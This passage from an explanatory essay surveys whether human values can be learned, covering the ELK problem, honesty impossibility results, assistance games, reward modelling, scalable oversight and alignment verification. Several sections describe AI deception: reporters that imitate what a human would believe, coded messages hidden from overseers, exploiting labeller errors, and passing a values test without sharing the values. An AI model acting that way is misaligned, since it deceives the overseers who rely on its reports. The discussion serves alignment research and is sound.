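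Vitaly Feldman showed in 2009 that the answer also depends on the setting. In the agnostic case, where no rule fits the labels perfectly, asking about chosen cases never makes a hard class easy if a fast method must work for every distribution of examples. This is because the learner can answer its own questions. It collects a large sample of labelled desserts, uses those labels to answer questions about desserts in the sample, and answers "no" about all others. A method that works for every distribution must also work when desserts are drawn only from this sample, and a reasonably simple rule that does well on a large sample also does well on new desserts. But when every combination of features is equally likely, Feldman found a class that is easy to learn with questions and hard without them, again under a cryptographic assumption.

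### Do values resemble the hard cases?

We can easily invent a person whose values are hard to learn. Suppose a man likes a dessert if and only if its recipe, encrypted under a fixed key, begins with a 1. If the encryption is secure, no robot with feasible computing power can predict his verdict on a new dessert much better than chance, however many other desserts it has asked him about. But the man himself would need the key to know which desserts he liked, and nobody has tastes like this.

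The hard cases are hard because someone designed them to hide a secret. Most people, however, have reasons to want at least some others to understand them, and those others often do. Human brains can therefore handle many ordinary cases, which suggests that a learner with the right starting assumptions can too.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging whether someone is being irrational to social skills, which feel simple to us but are extremely complex to define in an algorithm. That makes values hard to write down, but it doesn't make them hard to learn, since machines learn to recognise faces from examples even though nobody can write down the rules for doing it.

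Ordinary life has a loose parallel to the signatures. A man may speak frankly only to people he trusts and say "lovely" to everyone else. A robot he doesn't trust then learns nothing by questioning him, however cleverly it chooses its questions. Unlike a secret key, though, his frank opinions are known to other people, such as his sister, who might tell the robot what he said.

Nobody has proved that actual human values contain a cryptographic puzzle or that they don't. People judge everyday preferences easily, which is some evidence that their values don't contain one. It is much weaker evidence about what people would want in situations nobody has faced yet.

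### An honest report from a machine

A machine that knew more than its users could be a valuable source of side-information if it answered honestly. Training it to do so is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, which a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center called an open problem central to alignment. In the report and the contest that followed, a long run of proposed solutions failed, but this falls far short of proving that no solution exists.

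In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a security camera will show, and its reporter reads the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor's state indicates about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief steals the diamond and hacks the camera so that it still shows one, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

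In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited proposals for training methods that would produce the translator. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave 24 honourable mentions, at a total cost of $274,000. A proposal earned a prize if ARC judged that it dealt with every counterexample listed so far. ARC then grouped about 90% of the submissions into families and gave counterexamples to each family.

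One family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. This favours the translator over the simulator, which gives the same answer whether or not the thief has hacked the camera. But a bad reporter could also vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick any story consistent with the video.

Another family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers help a second AI with some task. A bad reporter could pass information to the second AI in code, for instance through its choice of words. Contestants tried to block this by restricting the form of the answers and requiring them to be mutually consistent. ARC replied that a reporter might still hide a message in details that people can't check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. It acknowledged that such a code might not always be feasible and that this counterexample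 needed a further pessimistic assumption.

A third approach assumed that an honest reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes a little. If a thief puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, faster on each attempt, at some point the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator's answer then suddenly switches from "no" to "yes", while the translator's stays the same. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so the translator's answers may change more abruptly than the simulator's.

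### Counterexamples and proofs

These counterexamples don't prove a general impossibility theorem. A proof would have to cover learners that nobody has thought of, not just the 197 proposals ARC examined. Each counterexample also shows only that a method could fail in some conceivable case. For example, one set of proposals compresses the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, and ARC doubted whether its counterexample to them was computationally feasible. The fact that the counterexamples describe different possible worlds is not an obstacle, because lower-bound proofs may also use a different world for each learner.

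*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that covers a whole class of methods. An answer is called truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the machine considers most probable. In suitable settings, a sufficiently capable machine with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so developers can reward honesty by rewarding correct answers wherever they can check them. The difficulty is how to reward honesty on questions whose answers they can't check.

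In one example from Friedl and colleagues, a machine learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Suppose the engineer's labels are all right during training, but some harder code would fool her. A machine that reports what it believes and one that predicts what she would say both get perfect scores in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favor some optimally performing machines over others, it may produce the one that predicts what she would say.

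The result is worse if the person labelling the code makes predictable mistakes during training. If she mislabels 2% of the code in a pattern the machine can learn, an honest machine that is always right agrees with her 98% of the time, while one that predicts her labels agrees 100% of the time. Friedl and colleagues prove that every "robustly capable" machine is then dishonest, partly because they define a robustly capable machine as one that gets the best possible score on her labels. A developer who accepted 98% agreement could still end up with the honest machine.

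An optimist can deny the premise of indifference. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and developers may be able to inspect a machine's workings as well as its answers. The theorem shows only that developers can't be certain of avoiding a dishonest machine, and doesn't give the probability of getting one. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and machines divide the world into the same variables, and leave open what honesty would mean if the variables differed. That assumption makes the problem easier, so dropping it wouldn't help the optimist.

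### Eliciting latent knowledge in 2026

The problem remains open because nobody has shown a method that works in every case, and the theorem by Friedl and colleagues doesn't cover methods that favour honest machines for reasons other than their scores.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved to more basic questions. It hopes to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic by analysing its structure, without waiting for examples. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates for simple, wide networks with random weights that are much better than those from random sampling. Trained networks, however, have far more structure to explain. An older idea, detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, is more directly relevant to the diamond example, but an ARC researcher writes that it is mostly on hold and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined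 conjecture.

He also describes a worst case for inspecting a network's internals. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the finished code reveals anything beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network were scrambled this way, someone who could read only the finished network might be unable to tell a translator from a simulator. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching the network throughout training and recording each new structure as it forms.

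*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, in which a system has to state its reasoning about hidden facts in ordinary language. Training penalises the system for giving those statements mutually inconsistent probabilities, which should expose explanations that sound plausible but don't support the conclusion. This applies only to knowledge the system can put into words, and the paper concedes that it doesn't fully resolve the problem.

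*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under many levels of oversight, telling it which level applies, and then asking it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. The model is meant to extend the pattern from weaker evaluators to one better than any in its training. But the training data contain no verdicts from an ideal evaluator, so they are consistent with more than one account of how that evaluator would judge. Whether the model learns the right account depends on how it generalises, which developers would have to test on questions whose answers they can check independently.

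## What an impossibility result would mean for research programmes

Few research programmes in AI alignment need a machine to learn everything a person values. An impossibility result could therefore end one programme, make another harder and have no effect on a third, depending on what each has to learn and what evidence it uses.

### Inferring a whole reward function from behaviour

Ambitious value learning, the most demanding programme, tries to infer from behaviour a utility function that a machine could safely maximise. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* explains why researchers set this goal. A robot that merely imitates the man in the kitchen will buy cake every night, whether or not that is a mistake. To do better than he does, it has to separate his mistakes from his values. The essay adds that if safe methods can't outperform people, economic incentives will probably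 lead to the use of unsafe methods that can.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already rules out the version of this programme in which the machine gets only a record of behaviour. Researchers who continue with the programme have to add assumptions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, Shah describes his work on biases as a search for weaker assumptions than the usual ones under which the method still works reasonably well.

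This version would also fail if small errors in the assumed decision rule made the inferred values badly wrong, a possibility Skalse raised. A proof that the method needs a lot of data would be less serious, because people constantly produce records of their behaviour.

### Assistance games

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the best-known kind of assistance game, in which a machine tries to maximise a reward function that only the person knows. The machine's uncertainty gives it a reason to ask questions and avoid drastic actions.

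The machine doesn't always have to resolve that uncertainty. Suppose the robot considers worlds A and B equally likely, and the shop sells the fruit tart that is worth 0.8 in either world. Cake and fruit are each worth 0.5 on average, so the robot buys the tart. It gets 0.2 a day less than a robot that knows the man's values, but it never does badly.

The robot can lose this caution if its model of the man is wrong. Suppose it believes that a man who values cake eats it every night, while a weak-willed man eats it on five nights in six. In reality both kinds of man eat it every night, so the evenings contain no information about which kind he is. But each cake he eats multiplies the robot's odds on world A by 1.2. After eight evenings the robot is 81% sure and switches from the tart to cake. After 26 it is over 99% sure and has little reason to ask him anything.

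Assistance games share a weakness with inference from behaviour, since both can infer the wrong values if their model of the person is wrong. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse gives this as one reason to study how such errors affect the inferred values. If the evidence can't identify some of a person's values, the robot is only limited in how well it can do. But if every realistic model made the robot confident for bad reasons, the assistance-game programme would lose its main safety argument.

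### Training on human ratings

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a method that separates what a machine should achieve from how to achieve it. User feedback trains a reward model, which then provides the rewards for training an agent.

Methods that learn a reward from people's ratings usually assume that the ratings reflect the true reward, apart from Boltzmann noise. This is a normative assumption about how to interpret the ratings, and because the designers have already made it, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out these methods.

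Errors that raters share are a greater threat. The lower bound that Shi and colleagues proved implies that a lasting bias can keep average regret above zero, however many people give ratings. That would rule out a guarantee that the system will eventually serve people perfectly, but it wouldn't make ratings useless. If raters overlook one factual error in 20, training on their judgements can still remove many of the other 19.

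The limits matter more when a machine does things that people can't. Skalse argues that every way of specifying goals except reward optimisation is inherently limited by what people already know how to do. A chess program that only imitates strong players might become slightly better than any of them by combining their best play. To invent completely new strategies, it needs something like a reward to maximise. The rules of chess supply that reward, but in most of life people would have to judge strategies they don't understand.

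### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is meant to help people make those judgements. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Task decomposition splits a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer. UK AISI also lists recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other systems.

Suppose the man wants to know whether a food supplement is safe to take with his medicine. He can't assess the research himself, but if two AI systems disagree about the answer, one could point him to a sentence in a leaflet that refutes the other's claim. He then only has to understand that sentence. The robot may still not know how he ranks health against cake, but it doesn't need to know that to answer his question.

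Most theorems about inferring values from behaviour therefore have little bearing on scalable oversight. Friedl and colleagues' result about honesty matters more, because scalable oversight relies on getting true information from AI systems that have more information than their judges. It would fail if people made predictable mistakes about even the small steps and the AI systems could exploit those mistakes.

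A method that works could still be too unreliable for some uses. UK AISI notes that proofs about debate establish properties such as honesty in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, a system that makes a million decisions will fail about 100 times. UK AISI's agenda includes the question of whether anyone can restrict what the system is able to do in those cases.

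### Following instructions

If a man asks a robot for a kilogram of apples, the robot has to know what his words mean and what he takes for granted, such as that it shouldn't steal them. It doesn't need to know what he would want in situations he has never considered, so a proof that nobody can learn his full reward function would make no difference to this task.

Some instructions are harder because they refer to his values. To follow "Don't let me waste money", the robot has to work out which purchases he would consider a waste. If it can't tell whether he regrets the cake, it won't know whether to stop buying it. An impossibility theorem about ordinary requests like this would be much more damaging than one about complete reward functions. Anyone defending it would also have to explain how human assistants carry out such requests.

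The consequences of the main negative results, including some that nobody has proved, are as follows:

| Negative result | Status | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour fits every reward function if the decision rule is unknown | proved | ends inference from behaviour alone; assistance games need a model of the person from another source |
| Small errors in any realistic model of people cause large errors in inferred values | open | ends most inference from behaviour and removes the safety argument for assistance games |
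| Raters share a lasting error that nobody can correct | the resulting loss is proved; the size of the error is a matter for experiment | limits what training on ratings can guarantee |
| A person's values take too many questions to learn in full | proved for values without structure | makes a full reward function unaffordable; hardly affects simple instructions |
| People misjudge even small steps when they have help | a matter for experiment | ends scalable oversight for the tasks concerned |
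| No realistic help gives any learner an acceptable loss | unproved | ends every programme that aims to serve people well in general; systems with narrow, checked tasks could remain |

### Clickbait

Armstrong thinks his theorem with Mindermann matters in practice, even for ordinary products. He imagines a company such as Facebook that wants to show its users less clickbait. Its programmers choose some examples, record how people engage with them, and train a neural network to find other posts that get similar engagement. They label the clear cases, correct the network's errors and retrain it several times.

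Programmers could train a network to recognise dogs in much the same way as one that recognises clickbait, but for dogs they would have a fairly objective definition to check their labels against. Armstrong roughly defines clickbait as something a person is likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. A company can measure clicks, but what people ultimately want is a preference, which its programmers have to judge for themselves.

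Suppose the network flags recipes as clickbait because people open them and leave within ten seconds. The programmers call this a bug and exempt recipes, assuming that cooks only wanted to check an ingredient and left satisfied. The assumption is probably right, but the engagement data would look the same if the cooks had left disappointed. More generally, Armstrong points out in *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* that programmers who correct an error in a value-learning system are often adding their own preferences to it.

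He considers it largely valid for programmers to use their own assumptions, because people make such similar assumptions about each other, and for now it may be the only way. But he wants programmers to realise that they are doing it. Their users may see things differently, and assumptions that work for familiar posts may fail for new ones. The programmers would then have to patch the system with further assumptions.

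### Are shared assumptions good enough?

One critic replied that Armstrong's argument would prove too much, because one could use similar reasoning to "get a proof that computers don't have files". Somebody who simulated every particle in a computer could predict its behaviour without mentioning files. In practice, we assume that the files are whatever the file viewer shows. The critic suggested assuming that people's actions serve their values better than most possible actions would, which would give "a meaningful but not perfect definition of 'values'".

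Kosoy takes a similar view in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She compares the idea that people have well-defined values to the idea that the sun has a centre of mass. Astronomers can use the sun's centre of mass in their calculations even though physicists can't say exactly which particles belong to the sun. She adds that anyone who asks whether an AI system is safe or good already assumes that people have more or less definite values.

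Armstrong regards much of this disagreement as a difference of emphasis. He says a conclusion doesn't follow without a certain assumption, and his critics answer that the assumption is obviously true. He concedes that they are closer to the truth about people judging other people, but he thinks his result matters more for powerful AI systems that could change the world in strange ways.

The critics have the better case on the clickbait filter, because the programmers can ask users whether they miss the posts it removed, and a mistake does little harm. Armstrong's concern is stronger where nobody has experience to check the assumption against. If a machine could remove the man's desire for cake, people who agree about his dinner might disagree about whether that would help him, and the programmers' own view would then decide the matter.

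### Unlearnable values and safe behaviour

The lower bounds in most impossibility theorems concern regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible service. Avoiding serious harm can take far less knowledge than providing that service. For example, a robot that buys the man the wrong dessert every day has a regret of 1 a day, but it isn't dangerous.

UK AISI's idea of upper and lower bounds on the true reward illustrates this. Suppose the robot knows only the following about three purchases:

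| Purchase | Lowest possible reward | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| cake | −1 | 1 |
| fruit | −1 | 1 |
| mushrooms that a stranger picked | −1,000 | 3 |

The robot can't tell which purchase is best, and it may well be the mushrooms. But the robot can avoid disaster by refusing to buy anything whose lowest possible reward is below −1. To do this, it only needs to know that some mushrooms are deadly and that the man would not want to be poisoned.

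Designers can also limit what a system does. Taylor et al. (2016) ask which objectives would discourage a machine from having a large impact or many side effects, so that it behaves acceptably even when its objective doesn't quite match its designers' intentions. Other designs make the machine cautious, for instance by using quantilisation or having it ask a mentor. Someone else can also check the machine's actions. One of the two goals in AISI's *Our priority research areas* is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them. Building such a barrier requires recognising dangerous actions, but not a complete account of human values.

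All these methods have drawbacks. A robot that buys nothing when in doubt may leave the man hungry, and if it is responsible for his medicine, doing nothing could kill him. UK AISI identifies a less obvious drawback, which is that when a system declines to answer difficult questions, its overseers can't see its answers or use them for training. In its agenda, UK AISI therefore calls for methods that let a system decline while its overseers still learn as much as possible and their total regret stays bounded.

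### Testing a machine's values

Checking whether a machine shares someone's values can be easier than learning those values. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design something like a driving test for robots. They call a robot's policy $\pi'$ $\varepsilon$-value aligned with a person whose reward function is $R$ if, in every state $s$,

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \varepsilon.$$

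Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the person could expect from that state, and $V^{\pi'}_R(s)$ is what the robot's policy would deliver.

Suppose that the robot and the man both score desserts for health and taste, and each adds up the scores with his or its own weights. The man gives the two features equal weight:

| Dessert | Health | Taste | Total for the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 0 | 3 | 3 |
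| fruit | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| oatcakes | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the robot gives health a weight of $h$ and taste a weight of $t$, it will buy fruit whenever

$$2h - t > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 2t - h > 0.$$

The man can check this by asking whether the robot prefers fruit to cake and fruit to oatcakes. If it answers yes to both, its weight on health is between half and twice its weight on taste. He doesn't know the exact ratio, but every ratio in that range leads to the right purchase. The preferences have to be strict, because a robot that gave both features zero weight would find fruit no worse than the others and might buy anything.

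Brown and colleagues prove that a test of this kind can verify exact alignment if the robot is rational and its reward is a weighted sum of features that it shares with the person. The tester can ask for the robot's weights, its rewards for particular states, its estimates of long-term value, or its preferences between courses of action. The same test works for every robot that meets these assumptions.

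This guarantee covers only the environment that the test was designed for. A stronger theorem covers every environment with the same states and the same true reward function, without requiring shared features. Two experiments are enough for this, however many states there are, whereas the number needed for Amin and Singh's method of learning a reward function grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

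Amin and Singh's gambles suggest why. Their observer has to adjust the odds over several rounds, but a tester who already knows the right values needs only two experiments, one with the odds slightly too high and one with them slightly too low. If the robot accepts every gamble in the first and refuses every gamble in the second, its value for each food lies in the narrow range between them. But like their observer, the tester has to be able to build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in it.

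Verification takes little effort here because the tester already knows the answers. Brown and colleagues also tried the harder case, in which people can compare options but can't write down their reward function. Their program asked a person for preferences about simulated driving, then turned the answers into a test. With a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them used six of the 100 comparisons it started from. In a pilot study with human preferences, accuracy was 72%. If the man in the kitchen made comparisons that reflect what his friends like to hear, a robot could pass his test by sharing that bias.

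The type of question matters too. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given situation, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time. The theorems also assume that the robot answers truthfully. A robot that recognised the test and aimed to pass could give the right answers regardless of its values, which again raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

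### What the research agendas ask of theory

UK AISI asks theorists for positive or negative results about what it calls hidden rewards, which depend on facts that a machine never observes directly. For instance, people care about suffering and biodiversity, but a language model receives only text. Some existing methods learn hidden variables that are supposed to represent objects or causes, but UK AISI argues that nothing makes those variables correspond to the things people value. Its questions about identifiability and the number of labels concern hidden rewards.

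AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls for theoretical models of what goes wrong in reward modelling. It distinguishes mistakes in human judgements from mistakes the reward model makes when extending those judgements to new cases. It suggests modelling the human mistakes as the result of people seeing only part of what happened, or having much less time than the machine.

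The institute also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund that covers these questions among many others. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the first round at over £27 million. It says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

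Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of agents, partly to find out whether a machine would have enough information to learn human values in a practical amount of time. She rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour alone can't reveal a goal. Her proposed measure favours goals that a person's policy serves well and penalises goals that take many bits to describe. The goal "do exactly what this person does" scores poorly because describing it takes about as many bits as describing the person's whole policy, and so does the goal of ruining the person's health if they do little to achieve it.

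The measure assumes that people pursue their goals fairly competently, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann would call normative. The measure also isn't supported by a proof yet. Kosoy conjectured that the behaviour of an ideal agent determines its utility function, apart from minor differences. She has since noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

Kosoy also points out that a machine could presumably infer someone's goal exactly only if that person already pursued it perfectly, in which case the machine couldn't improve on what they did. With anyone else, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of the machine's better planning. She suggests giving the machine other advantages, such as more possible actions or faster computation. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she lists her group's main subjects as learning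 from structure in the world, agents that reason about their own thinking and can handle traps, and interactions between several agents.

The first question in Skalse's agenda is how best to express goals to AI systems. If the answer is reward functions, researchers also need a way to measure the difference between two of them. Comparing the numbers directly can be misleading. If one function assigns 0.01 to cake and 0 to fruit, and another assigns 0 to cake and 0.01 to fruit, the numbers are almost the same but the preferences are opposite. Rescaling a function changes its numbers without changing the preferences, so a theorem that no learner can get close to the true numbers might have no practical importance. Skalse wants a measure that predicts how much true reward a machine would lose by maximising the wrong function, and methods for using a learned function safely when its error is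 known to be below some limit.

In early 2025, he thought a mathematical theory of how to specify what we want from AI systems was realistic within one to three years if the subject got more attention. He acknowledged that such a theory wouldn't solve the separate problem of making a trained system pursue the specified goal. If reward learning can't work in practice, he expects the research to establish precisely why, so that others can use the explanation to choose what to try next.
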